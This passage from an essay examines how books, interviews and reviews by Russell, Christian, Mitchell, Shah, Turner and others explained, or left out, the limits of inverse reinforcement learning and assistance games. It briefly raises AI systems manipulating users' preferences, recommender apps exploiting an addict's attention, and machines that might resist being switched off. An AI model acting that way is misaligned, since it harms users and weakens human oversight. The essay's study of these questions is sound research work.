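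He made a similar choice in his short essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he says that one of the basic results holds only under certain assumptions about the machine's initial beliefs. He treats imperfectly rational people as one of several cases that researchers can add to the basic model, which keeps the essay at level 1 on irrationality. The open problems he singles out are how to weigh different people's interests and what to do about preferences that change.

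Lack of time does not explain these differences. Russell reached level 3 in a TED talk of fifteen and a half minutes, but only level 2 in two much longer interviews the year after his book came out. He reached level 4 when an interviewer who knew the 2018 result asked him about it, and the exchange on irrational people took about ten minutes. His research has remained consistent with what he told Perry. In the May 2026 paper he co-wrote about people who are still discovering their tastes, what an observer can learn depends on what the observer assumes about their mistakes.

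## Brian Christian's The Alignment Problem

While Russell was describing his own research, Brian Christian, a writer who studied computer science and philosophy, approached it as a reporter. He began working full-time on *The Alignment Problem* in 2016, interviewed about a hundred researchers, and published the book in 2020, almost two years after Armstrong and Mindermann's conference paper. He had some ties to the field, since he had been a visiting scholar at Berkeley since 2012 and was an affiliate of Russell's research center there. His own page for the book lists a National Academies award for science communication and an endorsement from Russell.

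Two chapter-by-chapter summaries show how Christian explains IRL in the book: SuperSummary's commercial study guide, *The Alignment Problem*, and an unsigned web page, *The Alignment Problem, by Brian Christian*. Christian has also told much of the story himself in a March 2021 interview, *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), and in an essay, *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025). These sources agree on the order of events, but some finer points come only from the unsigned summary and are less certain.

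### The toddler and the helicopter

Christian opens chapter 8, "Inference," with a 2006 study by the psychologists Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello. A man with his arms full of magazines fumbles at a closed cabinet, and a toddler opens it for him without being asked or rewarded. Christian told Wiblin that children can do this at about 18 months, years before they understand that other people's beliefs may differ from their own. In passages readers have posted on Goodreads' *The Alignment Problem Quotes*, he considers reading intentions from actions fundamental to human thought and an important goal for AI.

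The scene also illustrates the limit on IRL, because the man is failing at what he wants to do. A child who assumed that people always do what they want would conclude that he likes standing at a shut cabinet with a pile of magazines. The toddler opens the door because she interprets his fumbling as failure, which she could not have learned from the fumbling itself. Christian's essay calls the ability to infer goals more or less hardwired. In the interview, he said that "human priors are pretty well tuned" when discussing why children copy even the pointless steps of a demonstration. He told listeners that children start with useful assumptions, but he did not add that a machine would need to get such assumptions from somewhere.

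Christian then turns to Russell's question about why people all over the world walk in much the same way. According to the unsigned summary, Christian explains that simple objectives, such as using the least energy or moving with the least jerkiness, do not fully account for it. So it may be easier to infer the objective from examples than to write it down.

The evidence that such inference can work comes from driving and flying. In the interview, Christian described an early driving simulator by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. To imitate a driver directly, a program would need examples of what to do in a huge number of traffic situations. It is much simpler to state the driver's goals, which are to avoid hitting things, keep moving, and stay to the right unless passing. Christian also discussed the Stanford helicopter, which Russell uses as an example too. He said the program could work out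 what stunt the pilot was attempting even if the pilot never quite managed it, and he called this "extremely encouraging."

The helicopter is a favorable case because many of a pilot's errors are random. Suppose he tries five times to finish a loop where he started, and ends up 2 meters to the left, 1 to the right, 1 to the left, 2 to the right, and once on target. The errors average out to zero, so the program can recover the loop he intended. But if he ends up 3 meters to the left every time, the flights alone are not enough to determine whether he meant to. Someone who knows what a loop should look like has to supply that information. The weak-willed dieter is like the pilot who always drifts left, because his weakness pushes him toward the cake every evening.

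### Nine hundred comparisons

Christian next describes a way to teach tasks that nobody can demonstrate. In 2017, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dario Amodei and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The robot first wriggled at random. A person compared two short clips at a time and picked the one that looked slightly more like a backflip, and the program used each choice to revise its estimate of the reward function. After about 900 choices, which took an hour, the robot was landing backflips. In his 2025 essay, Christian traces the training of ChatGPT back to this experiment.

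Choosing a clip is still behavior, so the program needs an assumption about how choices relate to wants. The usual assumption is noisy rationality:

P(she picks clip A) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)),

where R(A) and R(B) are the values of the two clips to her. If A is worth 2 more than B, she picks A 88 percent of the time. But a person for whom A is worth 2 *less*, and who tends to pick the clip she likes less, also picks A 88 percent of the time. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pair again. It is absurd for backflips, but less so for a person who keeps choosing videos that make her miserable.

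Wiblin asked whether the method could teach a machine something as general as helpfulness, and suspected it might take an impossible amount of data. Christian agreed that scaling up would be hard. He imagined showing people two simulated front pages of the *New York Times* from 2030 and asking which portrays a happier world. The 2018 result concerns a difficulty that remains even when the machine has all the data there is, but listeners would conclude from this exchange that the difficulty is getting enough data.

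The chapter ends with cooperative IRL. SuperSummary reports that Christian connects it with research on parenting and teaching, where each side also tries to make itself understood. He then advises readers to be careful about what they do online, because machines are learning from it.

### The drinker and the app

Wiblin brought up an example from the book in which a system watches an alcoholic and infers that one of his goals is to drink a lot. Christian replied with a real case. Someone he knew with an alcohol addiction had noticed that an app had learned to show them drinks, because apps record how many milliseconds an image stays on the screen. He added that a person who can't resist a drink in the fridge may still manage to pour out all the alcohol in the house. Such a person acts on two conflicting wishes, and Christian said that researchers "don't really have good formal models for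 that yet."

The "yet" suggests that further research will produce the models. Better models would help, but somebody would still have to decide that pouring the alcohol away shows what the person really wants and that staring at the picture does not. That decision is a normative assumption, even though most people would make it.

Christian's remedy relies on the same assumption. He proposes rules that would let people see what a system believes about their preferences and correct it. A drinker could then tell the system that he is trying to stop, but this would work only if the system gave his correction more weight than his staring. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in a 2021 post also titled *The Alignment Problem*, objected that Facebook's model of him probably uses patterns too complicated for him to understand, so such a rule would force the company to simplify the model. He wanted fewer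 advertisements for foods containing eggs that the label does not describe as pasture-raised, and thought that more sophisticated AI would solve many such problems better than regulation could. That is plausible for the eggs, because he reads the ingredients and then refuses to buy, so his behavior already shows what he wants, while the drinker's behavior gives conflicting evidence.

Companies make similar decisions for their users. Christian described how Twitter could use techniques from the IRL family to improve its notifications. The company assumes that uninstalling the app is bad and looks for earlier patterns of use that predict it. But uninstalling Twitter may be the best decision for someone who is trying to spend less time on their phone.

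### How much of the limit the book contains

According to the unsigned summary, Christian tells readers that many reward functions fit the same behavior. He calls IRL an ill-posed problem, meaning one without a unique solution, but says this is often harmless because the competing explanations predict the same behavior. Matching predictions are enough for flying a helicopter, but helping the man who eats cake every evening requires knowing which explanation is right.

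Christian also says that the methods make assumptions about human error. Both summaries report that Ng and Russell's first algorithms assumed that people act perfectly. The unsigned summary adds that Christian presents Brian Ziebart's later method as a correction, because it assumes only that people are noisily rational. Ziebart's program learned the route preferences of Pittsburgh taxi drivers and could guess where a driver was heading. In chapter 9, "Uncertainty," Christian warns that a machine with too simple a model of what someone wants may dismiss that person's later objections as irrational.

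Christian was more explicit in the interview. He imagined a driver who, reaching for a drink, hits the autopilot's off switch with her elbow. The car should probably stay in control, so it needs a model of her mistakes. He said the existing models of how behavior relates to preferences are "pretty rudimentary," and that filling them in could draw on the whole of cognitive science.

He also said that a machine which assumes people always do exactly what they want might run into an apparent contradiction and conclude that their preferences are "gibberish." This can happen if the machine considers only simple preferences, but not if it considers every possible reward function, so the data need not show that its assumption is wrong. If the drinker pours away his whisky on Monday and buys more on Friday, a reward function that gives a point for pouring whisky away on Mondays and for buying it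 on Fridays fits him perfectly, and the machine will help him do both.

Neither summary attributes to Christian the further point that behavior cannot supply the missing assumption. Christian knew some of Armstrong's work, since he mentions him in chapter 9, but for a different idea, discouraging machines from making large changes to the world. I have not checked whether he cites the 2018 paper in the conclusion or the endnotes. A reader's notes from 2021, *The Alignment Problem*, mention that he acknowledges possible blind spots in the book in its conclusion. The notes don't specify them, so he may discuss the issue there.

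### Whether a history has room for the proof

The gap might be explained by how Christian tells the history of IRL, as a series of methods that each solve a problem the previous one left open. A proof that one problem will stay open doesn't lead to a new method, so it is easy to leave out. This structure also makes the assumptions about people look temporary, although each new method relies on its own.

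| Method | What it makes unnecessary | What it assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and Russell's algorithms | Writing the reward function by hand | She acts perfectly |
| Ziebart's taxi model | Perfect behavior | She chooses better routes more often than worse ones |
| Comparing clips | Someone who can perform the task | She usually picks the clip she prefers |
| Cooperative IRL | A person who ignores the machine | She knows what she wants and acts accordingly |

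The table shows designers replacing one assumption about human rationality with another. Under Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, they can do no more than that if they have only behavior to go on. The change from perfect to noisy rationality may nonetheless lead a reader to expect that later models will eventually arrive at the truth about people.

Rohin Shah's 2020 review of the book, also titled *The Alignment Problem*, fits this explanation. Shah wrote that the final part, "Normativity," deals with the problem of building systems that pursue people's often unknown objectives. Nearly everything he lists from that part is a technique, including imitation, IRL, learning from preferences and ways of limiting a machine's impact. He most enjoyed the stories of how researchers arrived at their ideas, and compared the book to a well-organized literature survey. He did not mention the 2018 result,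 although Armstrong and Mindermann thank him in their paper. This is weak evidence about the book, since he was summarizing what it covers, not looking for omissions.

However, Christian did include an impossibility proof elsewhere. In the first part of the book, he describes COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The news organization ProPublica accused it of racial bias, and the company behind it disagreed. Researchers then proved that several reasonable definitions of fairness cannot all hold when groups reoffend at different rates. That proof fit the story because it explained why the two sides could not agree, whereas the 2018 result was not tied to a public dispute.

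An account of successive improvements also doesn't have to end with the problem solved. Anca Dragan, one of the inventors of cooperative IRL, goes through much the same series in her talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*. After describing how researchers moved from writing objectives by hand to learning them and staying uncertain about them, she asks, "So we're good now, right?" She answers no, then explains what goes wrong when the model of the human is mistaken.

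Christian's aim for the book probably mattered as much as its form. He told Wiblin that earlier authors had pulled the fire alarm, and that he wanted to describe what people were doing in response. A writer with that aim will naturally choose to write about methods rather than proofs of their limits.

In his 2025 essay, Christian asks instead what it would mean for a machine to care for someone. He retells the same history, then points out that a machine using IRL would by default enable a compulsive gambler. He suggests four bases on which a machine could refuse what someone appears to want: the carer's own goals, the goals of the person's future self, the person's higher purposes, or some objective idea of what is good for them. These are all normative assumptions, and they can conflict. The cake eater's future self might be grateful for a kitchen without cake, while his highest purpose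 might be to enjoy his food. Christian does not choose between them or cite Armstrong and Mindermann, but he comes closer to their conclusion here than in the interview.

The interview is at level 3 on the scale of disclosure, because Christian says that a machine needs a model of human irrationality but doesn't say that it can't get one by watching people. The essay is also at level 3, and the book appears to be too, judging by the summaries of chapters 8 and 9. If the endnotes only cited the 2018 paper, that would show that Christian knew about it, but most readers would learn nothing from the citation. The book would reach level 4 only if its text or notes explained the paper.

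## How magazines and reviewers passed the idea on

Russell and Christian each had a whole book to explain inverse reinforcement learning, but journalists and reviewers had only a few paragraphs and had to choose which warnings to repeat.

### Very hard and impossible

In January 2020, less than four months after *Human Compatible* came out, Quanta Magazine published a long feature on Russell. The feature describes robots that learn preferences that people have never put into words, and suggests that AI "might be surprisingly good at inferring our mindsets and preferences."

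The robots in the feature learned from correct demonstrations, which a machine watching ordinary life would lack. Scott Niekum's laboratory at the University of Texas at Austin has a two-armed robot called Gemini, which watches a person put a fork to the left of a plate. At first Gemini can't tell whether forks go to the left of plates or always on that spot on the table. A few more demonstrations resolve the ambiguity because the person is laying the table correctly.

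Niekum's group also wrote a program called Bayesian T-REX, which learns from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best. The program looks for what happens more often as the demonstrations improve, and can infer the goal even if none of them is perfect. But the ranking already identifies which performances contain more mistakes. To apply this method to the man who eats cake every evening, someone would have to rank his evenings. If the evenings with the smallest slices ranked highest, the program would infer that he wants to eat less cake, but only because whoever ranked them had already decided that eating it was the mistake. Even if the man ranked the evenings himself, the program's designers would have to decide to trust his ranking more than his behavior.

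Russell warned in the feature that human behavior is so far from rational that "it could be very hard to reconstruct our true underlying preferences." He named changing preferences as the other major challenge.

"Very hard" is different from what Armstrong and Mindermann proved. Suppose the cake eater chooses between chocolate and lemon cake each evening and picks chocolate 51 percent of the time. An observer who knows that he is noisily rational wants to find out whether he slightly prefers chocolate or has no preference, in which case he would pick each cake half the time. Each choice shifts the odds so slightly that reaching odds of a thousand to one would take about 35,000 evenings on average, or 95 years. That is very hard, but the observer could speed it up by offering him several choices a night.

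Suppose the observer wants to know whether he loves cake or is a weak-willed dieter. Both explanations predict that he will eat cake tonight, so the odds after 95 years are the same as on the first evening. By Theorem 1, no new test could rule out either reward function.

A reader of the feature would think that inferring human preferences is the first kind of problem, which a large company with enough data might solve. The feature says machines will need to reason about people's short-term and long-term goals and their subconscious beliefs, but it doesn't say that someone has to give the machine an account of how people make mistakes. That puts it at level 2 on the disclosure scale, one below the book. It also retells the off-switch game without mentioning that the proof assumes a rational person.

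One of two ways Russell suggested to stop machines from catering to people's worst impulses is for robots to learn "meta-preferences," or preferences about how one's preferences may change. A robot would have to infer these from behavior too. If a woman complains that YouTube's recommendations are making her angrier but keeps watching, she may have a meta-preference that she fails to act on, or she may enjoy complaining.

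His other suggestion, which he called a gut feeling, was that programmers could give harmful preferences less weight. The programmers would then have to decide which preferences are harmful, which is hard to reconcile with his answer in the book that nobody should put values into the machine.

### Melanie Mitchell's doubts

In December 2022, Quanta Magazine published a more skeptical article than its earlier coverage, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. Mitchell wrote that many people working on alignment consider IRL the most promising approach. She quoted Christian as saying that it is "not such a stretch" to go from teaching a robot to do a backflip to teaching it helpfulness or kindness.

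Mitchell thought Christian was underestimating the difficulty, because kindness depends much more on context than anything machines had learned through IRL. People want an AI system to be truthful, for example, but may also want it to keep a secret or avoid insulting someone. She argued that machines must first grasp humanlike concepts, which she considered the most important open problem in AI.

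She mentions irrationality in one sentence, listing it with changing values as an obstacle to learning what people want. She does not raise identifiability as a concern. Her column is also at level 2, although it is much less optimistic than the 2020 feature.

Mitchell's objection and the 2018 result are independent of each other. Armstrong and Mindermann start with a machine that can predict everything a person does, so it must be able to handle whatever concepts that person uses. Such a machine might observe a woman who phones a difficult uncle every Sunday. It may have a perfect model of kindness and still be unable to determine whether she wants to be kind to him or wants to stop calling and can't face the argument. Mitchell's objection also gets weaker as machines become better at handling context, while the 2018 result applies however capable they are.

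Mitchell had already written about *Human Compatible* in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’* (2019), an opinion essay for the New York Times. She argued that people will not easily "insert" objectives into an intelligent machine, because its goals will develop along with its intelligence as it becomes part of human society. But Russell doesn't want people to insert objectives either. He wants machines to learn them from behavior. Mitchell covers the danger Russell described but not this proposal, so its limits could hardly come up.

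One of her arguments does bear on those limits. She suggested that emotions and "irrational" biases may be part of what makes people intelligent, and used the quotation marks because she doubted that they are really defects. She was arguing against the idea of a superintelligence without human weaknesses. But if she is right, it is also harder to tell which of a person's habits are mistakes, which anyone building a model of human error has to do.

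### What the reviewers of Human Compatible kept

Newspaper critics mostly admired Russell's book. Ian Sample of the Guardian called it the most important book on AI that year. A bookseller's page for the 2020 paperback reproduces nineteen endorsements, including one from the Financial Times that praises its "bracing intellectual rigour." None of the nineteen mentions learning preferences from behavior, but three say that Russell offers a solution. One of the three is by Daniel Kahneman, who found "a novel solution and a reason for hope" in the book. Russell had used Kahneman's cold-water experiment as an example of choices that could show either a mistake or a preference.

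The description on that page promises machines that are "provably deferential and provably beneficial." It leaves out Russell's warnings that this is an aspiration and that his proofs mostly assume a rational human. The text for the British reissue, in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Human Compatible has been Reissued in the UK in 2023* (2023), leaves them out too. It refers to changing the foundations of AI "to guarantee that machines pursue our objectives, not theirs."

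Reviewers in science magazines were more critical, but about other matters. In her Physics Today review, *Can artificial superintelligence match its hype?*, Dihal (2020) credited Russell with pioneering IRL and explaining it clearly, and raised no problem with the method. Her main complaint was that too many people write about superintelligence when existing AI already does harm. In Nature, Leslie attacked Russell's definition of intelligence, which he thought reduced it to skill at achieving goals. He was also not convinced that a "second intelligent species" would ever arrive, so he had little reason to ask how such machines would learn what people want.

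The blogger Scott Alexander took Russell's proposal more seriously. His *Book Review* (2020) explains that a machine should treat commands as evidence of what someone wants. If the machine starts turning his dog into paperclips and he lunges for the off switch, it learns that it was doing something wrong and lets him switch it off. Alexander does not mention that people sometimes reach for the switch by mistake. He says he skipped "a lot of controversial math" and points technically minded readers to some of the critics.

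Alexander keeps the warning about the machine's initial beliefs and sharpens it. In his example, a robot has good evidence that a woman values paperclips at 80 cents, when she values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. A robot that never considered this possibility can't learn it. But if it considers every possibility equally, it learns only that she valued them at 80 cents at 12:08 a.m. on January 14, while standing in her bedroom. Alexander found Russell's answer to this "half-meaningless and half-reassuring."

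A preference for simple explanations would solve much of Alexander's problem. The robot could start with a single value for all times, then try separate values for weekdays and weekends if the single value made bad predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity does not help in the same way when the robot is also unsure how the woman's values lead to her choices. Alexander's discussion of the proposal leaves out this second uncertainty, so his review is at level 0 even though it describes a real limit on learning.

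Two researchers with ties to Russell's center went further. Rohin Shah summarized the book in his Alignment Newsletter in October 2019 for readers who already knew the subject. He explained that Russell's third principle requires a model of how preferences produce behavior. He repeated Russell's point about routines, giving the example that becoming a fireman hadn't occurred to him while he was writing. He also pointed out that people who make requests have beliefs they don't state. Someone who asks a robot for coffee probably believes there is reasonably priced coffee nearby, so the robot should check with her before walking hundreds of miles to get it.

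Shah thought such a model would be "extremely hard to get completely right." He considered it plausible that people could correct its mistakes as they appeared, since an uncertain machine lets them switch it off, but he wasn't sure this would be enough. People would correct only the mistakes they objected to, and a dieter may well be glad when a robot brings him cake.

Shah also added a condition that Russell's passage on long-run learning lacks. He noted that a machine could go wrong because of its initial beliefs, or because it is mistaken about how its observations relate to what people want. He mentioned the second possibility briefly and was unsure whether it belonged to the argument he was discussing, but it is the one that matters in the case of Harriet's million cups of coffee.

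Alexander Turner's *Thoughts on “Human-Compatible”* (2019) comes closest of all the reviews to the 2018 result. Turner, who had worked at the center for two summers, wrote it the day after opening the book. He said that a machine would need a good enough "human mistake model" and would have to infer people's beliefs and preferences together. He then considered a machine that has computed everything a person would do. If Russell was really confident that the machine could extract the person's true preferences from that, Turner wrote, "maybe this is fine?" He suspected that Russell had more to say about this than he had put in the book.

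Armstrong and Mindermann had already shown that the machine could not infer human preferences without further assumptions. But Turner left how it would do so as a question, and a reader who didn't know their paper could easily think this was a gap in the book that Russell would fill.

Turner preferred a design that he thought would fail less badly. In it, a machine called Arthur predicts how a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he thought about it at length, and takes the action with the highest predicted rating. Arthur doesn't have to separate Hugh's preferences from his mistakes, because it only predicts ratings, which are behavior. One commenter objected that the designers would still have to specify what thinking about something at length means. Hugh might approve of a slice of cake after a minute's thought, reject it after an hour, and approve of it again after a week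 of reading about the pleasures of food, so choosing how long he thinks involves a normative assumption.

| Review | Mentions irrationality | Says a machine needs a model of it | Says behavior cannot supply the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, New York Times | Yes, but not as an obstacle to learning preferences | No | No |
| Dihal, Physics Today | No | No | No |
| Alexander, Slate Star Codex | No | No | No |
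| Shah, Alignment Newsletter | Yes | Yes | No |
| Turner, online response | Yes | Yes | No, but he asks whether knowing all of someone's behavior is enough |

Shah knew about the last point but didn't discuss it. His summary links to other posts on what happens when the model of human choice is wrong. He was writing for people who could follow those links, but a newspaper reader would have needed the explanation in the article itself.

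### A smoker called Bob

Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans, two machine-learning researchers, had already written a public post explaining what goes wrong when IRL uses a mistaken model of a person. Shah republished it in the series on learning human values that Turner recommends in his response. Steinhardt and Evans thought IRL was promising overall and wanted to warn the people working on it.

Many of their examples need no mathematics. In one, a man walks to a café that has already closed. If the machine assumes he knew it was closed, it will infer that he wanted a walk. In another, a woman keeps forgetting her password, and the machine infers that she enjoys resetting it.

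Steinhardt and Evans worked through an example in which Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and puts it off until the last day. The work lowers her utility by 1, and finishing brings a reward that shrinks slightly with each day of delay. A rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting gains her nothing. Steinhardt and Evans ran an algorithm that assumed Alice was rational apart from random errors. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finally did the work, its estimate of how much she cared returned to roughly its starting value, because it now attributed her behavior over the whole period to random error.

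A second algorithm allowed for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present, and it never inferred with high confidence that she didn't care. So a better model of human error can prevent a serious mistake. But the designers took that model from psychology and built it into the algorithm before the algorithm had any data on Alice's behavior.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that the model is right. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to reach a goal on day 100, a model that assumes she likes boring work will predict her behavior correctly 99 percent of the time. A model with the right goal could predict less accurately if it gets a few details of her plan wrong. As Shah noted when he republished the post, some of these problems would disappear if the model had full information about what a person would do. That information would show, for instance, whether she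 would take a shortcut to the goal.

Steinhardt and Evans conclude that even unlimited data on how someone would act in imagined situations would not let standard IRL algorithms find that person's true values. In their example, Bob has smoked for years and would go on smoking even if there were a treatment that always worked. He may be in denial about his health, or think that he would start again anyway. The theory that he values smoking predicts his behavior accurately in a wide range of imagined situations, but it doesn't follow that he values it. According to Steinhardt and Evans, people judge whether he values it by drawing on their experience of addiction and their insight into what others care about.

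Two people could agree about everything Bob would ever do and still disagree about whether a helpful machine should offer him cigarettes, because they disagree about what counts as a mistake on his part. One of them could reasonably argue that if Bob refuses a treatment that works, he must want to smoke, and many economists would start from that position.

Earlier in the post, Steinhardt and Evans argue that even a better algorithm could not learn the missing model, though the word "standard" might leave readers hoping otherwise. Their example is a pilot who hits back by reflex when someone attacks him. To decide whether the punch reveals anything about his values, a machine needs a model that connects values to actions. They write that it "cannot learn such a model because it never directly observes the mental processes" involved. This level 4 explanation takes two paragraphs and uses no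 equations.

Unlike Armstrong and Mindermann, Steinhardt and Evans prove nothing in their post and don't consider whether a preference for simple explanations would help. The notation in the post's other sections would put off most magazine readers, but a journalist could have retold Bob's story in about the space that Quanta gave to the fork and the plate. Steinhardt and Evans acknowledge that Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher quoted in the Quanta feature, had made many similar points on his blog.

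They also describe an approach similar to Turner's. If people's choices come closer to their true values when they take more time, consult experts or try the options first, a machine could aim to predict those choices. Bob's choice after a month without cigarettes might be a better guide to what he wants than the choice he makes with a lighter in his hand. The machine could learn what he would choose after that month, but someone would have to tell it to give that choice more weight.

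Later public explanations by researchers have been more technical. Skalse and Abate's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023), published on the website AIhub, describes their mathematical framework for finding out which errors each standard model of behavior can tolerate. Skalse's 2025 post, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumes that readers already know the basics of reinforcement learning.

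## Whether the omission made readers more optimistic

Most popular accounts of inverse reinforcement learning did not explain that a theory of human error can't be learned from behavior. The omission made readers too optimistic only if three claims are true: readers were optimistic about assistance games, the popular accounts made them so, and knowing the limit would have made them less so. Any of these could be false. A reader might be hopeful because she trusts Russell, or she might learn about the limit and not worry, as Russell did.

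### Russell's two reasons for optimism

People often ask Russell why he thinks AI researchers could give up fixed objectives when so much of the field relies on them. On page 179 of *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he answers that he is "quite optimistic" and gives the same two reasons as in his TED talk.

Russell's economic argument is that a careless company could damage its whole industry, and that machines that learn what their users want can do far more than machines with fixed objectives, because they can ask permission, try things out and accept correction. The 2018 result does not affect this argument, which is about what companies will want to build. But Russell himself weakens it two pages later, when he warns that the first company to sell a fully autonomous car will gain a huge advantage, which tempts manufacturers to cut corners, and that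 countries compete in the same way.

His other reason is that machines will have an enormous amount of human behavior to learn from, going back to Sumerian and Egyptian records of copper traded for barley. He asks readers to imagine an alien who visits Earth while everyone is away on holiday. The alien sees carpets on the floors and vases in the middle of the tables, and can begin to work out that people like soft surfaces and don't want their vases to break.

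The 2018 result weakens this reason for optimism. Suppose the alien looks into the kitchen of the man who eats cake every evening, and finds half a cake in the fridge and a diet book on the shelf. The man may be a dieter who keeps giving in, or a contented cake lover who bought the book to please his doctor. Any further clue the alien finds will also be something the man did. Looking into a million more kitchens would show how often cakes and diet books go together, but not which of them reflects what people want. So the abundance of data is a good reason for optimism only if a theory of how people give in to temptation can come from somewhere other than the data.

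Russell warns that the records contain propaganda, fiction and lies, and that even honest people may be deluded. But readers will probably take this to mean that machines must sort good evidence from bad, and more evidence usually helps with that.

### What readers took away

A few readers described their reactions online. The most hopeful wrote *Are Humans ‘Human Compatible’?* after three days with the book, and recommended the book to AI practitioners, social scientists and technology policymakers. This reader came away agreeing that people need to control AI, and added that they can, "according to Russell, with good engineering." The post describes a machine that regularly asks people what they want and then provides it, but does not address what the machine should do when their answers are mistaken. The post is the clearest sign that the book conveyed optimism to a reader, although its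 writer was partly reporting Russell's view.

A retired science-fiction writer who had watched all four Reith Lectures and highly recommended them was less convinced. Partway through the book, the writer posted *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, asking why anyone would want a machine to learn from people, who lie, steal and cheat. According to the writer, Russell said in the lectures that such a machine would not turn out evil, but never explained why.

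Russell answers this on page 179, in the chapter the writer was reading, by comparing such machines to criminologists, who study crime without becoming criminals. The writer finished the book and still thought Russell had glossed over the problem. The writer argued that if designers use laws and ethics to limit what a machine learns from people, then behavior is one of several sources of information, not the "ultimate" one. This is close to the idea of a normative assumption, though the writer reached it by worrying about wickedness rather than mistakes or identifiability. Someone replied that "you only need to specify which preferences are to be considered good," but conceded that this was much debated.

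Another newcomer finished the book frightened. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?* lists six worries, including whose preferences a machine should serve and whether it would manipulate people into wanting things that are easier to provide. Another is that people are often irrational and want different things from one minute to the next. The newcomer understood Russell to rely on a better science of psychology to reveal people's true preferences, and found this "kinda sketchy." The last is that the necessary research might itself require a dangerously intelligent machine. The newcomer never mentions the 2018 result. Russell's own account of the remaining work, which is at level 3 on the scale of disclosure, was enough to cause doubt.

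People who knew the field better also disagreed about the book. In an online discussion of introductions to AI risk, one commenter thought assistance games were far less promising than Russell suggested, and guessed that they provided less than 5 percent of the conceptual work needed to make AI safe. Another defended Russell, saying that the book lists many unsolved problems and that authors writing for the public don't put "probably" in every sentence. A third said that nearly all the difficulty lies in the rule a machine uses to update its beliefs about what people value, and that researchers tend to ignore that rule. Such a rule would include a model of human error.

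These readers are a poor sample, because people who post on such forums already care about AI risk, and worried readers have more reason to post than satisfied ones. Their posts do show that optimism was not the only response, and that several readers had doubts without knowing the theorem.

There is even less evidence about how readers would have reacted if they had known about the limit. Russell, Armstrong and Mindermann, and Steinhardt and Evans certainly knew about it, and all stayed hopeful. But researchers who have spent years on a method may be harder to discourage than someone who has just read about it.

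### Grants, hearings and policy documents

Russell's approach attracted a lot of money, but some of it came too early to show that the popular accounts had any influence. In August 2016, Open Philanthropy (2016), a grantmaking organization, recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch Russell's center at Berkeley and help establish AI safety as a field of research. That was eight months before the TED talk and more than a year before Armstrong and Mindermann's preprint. Conn (2016), in *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, announced that the center would work on training machines to understand "what a human really wants," so this hope was public before Russell's book or talk could have spread it.

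The January 2021 renewal came after both the book and the 2018 result. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2021) lists the renewal at $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice the first grant, to expand research and student training. Open Philanthropy also recommended $17,000 for a publicity firm to promote *Human Compatible*. It evidently wanted more people to read the book, but the grant isn't evidence of what readers concluded from it.

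Politicians listened to Russell too. He began his *Written Testimony* (2023) to a US Senate subcommittee by saying that he had spent the past decade on the problem of control, meaning how people can keep power over machines that become more powerful than them. He had worked on AI for more than forty years, so the senators had good reason to invite him whatever they thought of assistance games.

One search for policy documents that cite *Human Compatible* found none from governments. This is weak evidence, because a single search can miss documents and officials often use an idea without naming the book it came from. Only a survey of readers could show how common any of these reactions were. A general poll about AI would not show this, because people can be hopeful or fearful about AI without having heard of assistance games.

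### Other reasons for hope and doubt

Some readers may have been hopeful simply because the proposal was Russell's. He co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and one person who replied to the science-fiction writer had used it in college. But trust in Russell can also make people pessimistic. Bove (2026) introduced him in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* as a "top researcher" warning that the race could lead to human extinction.

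The off-switch argument probably also made people hopeful, because it is short and reassuring. A progress report by Russell's center, CHAI (2022), lists among its results that machines solving an assistance game "allow themselves to be switched off," and states no conditions there. The frightened newcomer repeated the argument in much the same form. Someone who remembers only this argument may trust assistance games without having thought about whether machines can learn what people want.

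Critics have since questioned the argument on grounds that do not depend on the 2018 result. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the argument assumes a machine that already tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which nobody knows how to build reliably. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a proposal by the philosopher Elliott Thornley for a machine that would accept shutdown without being uncertain about its goal, because it would have no preference between running for a longer time and a shorter one.

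*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to the whole framework. In an assistance game, the machine is uncertain which reward function a person has but assumes that she has one. Suppose a woman is torn between looking after her father and taking a job abroad, and cannot say that either matters more to her or that they matter equally. A machine that considers only complete rankings will treat her hesitation as noise and settle on a ranking anyway. A reader persuaded by this objection would lose confidence in assistance games even without having heard of planners or Occam's razor.

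AI companies, meanwhile, developed their products differently. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *AssistanceZero*. Developers train a language model on a huge amount of text, then on examples of good answers, and then to produce answers that people rate highly. Some also use written principles. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) calls reinforcement learning a dominant framework for the later stages of this training. Most people now encounter AI as a chatbot built in roughly this way, which makes a proposal about robots that watch them seem less relevant.

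Developers probably didn't choose this recipe because of the 2018 result, since training on ratings has the same limit. If someone prefers flattering answers, the developers still have to decide whether that preference reflects what she wants or a weakness. Laidlaw and colleagues give two other reasons why researchers had largely dismissed assistance games for complex tasks. Planning under uncertainty about someone's goal takes too much computing power, and the machine needs an accurate model of how people respond to it. The second reason is related to the 2018 result, but they treat it as a problem of predicting people correctly, which data can help solve.

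### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

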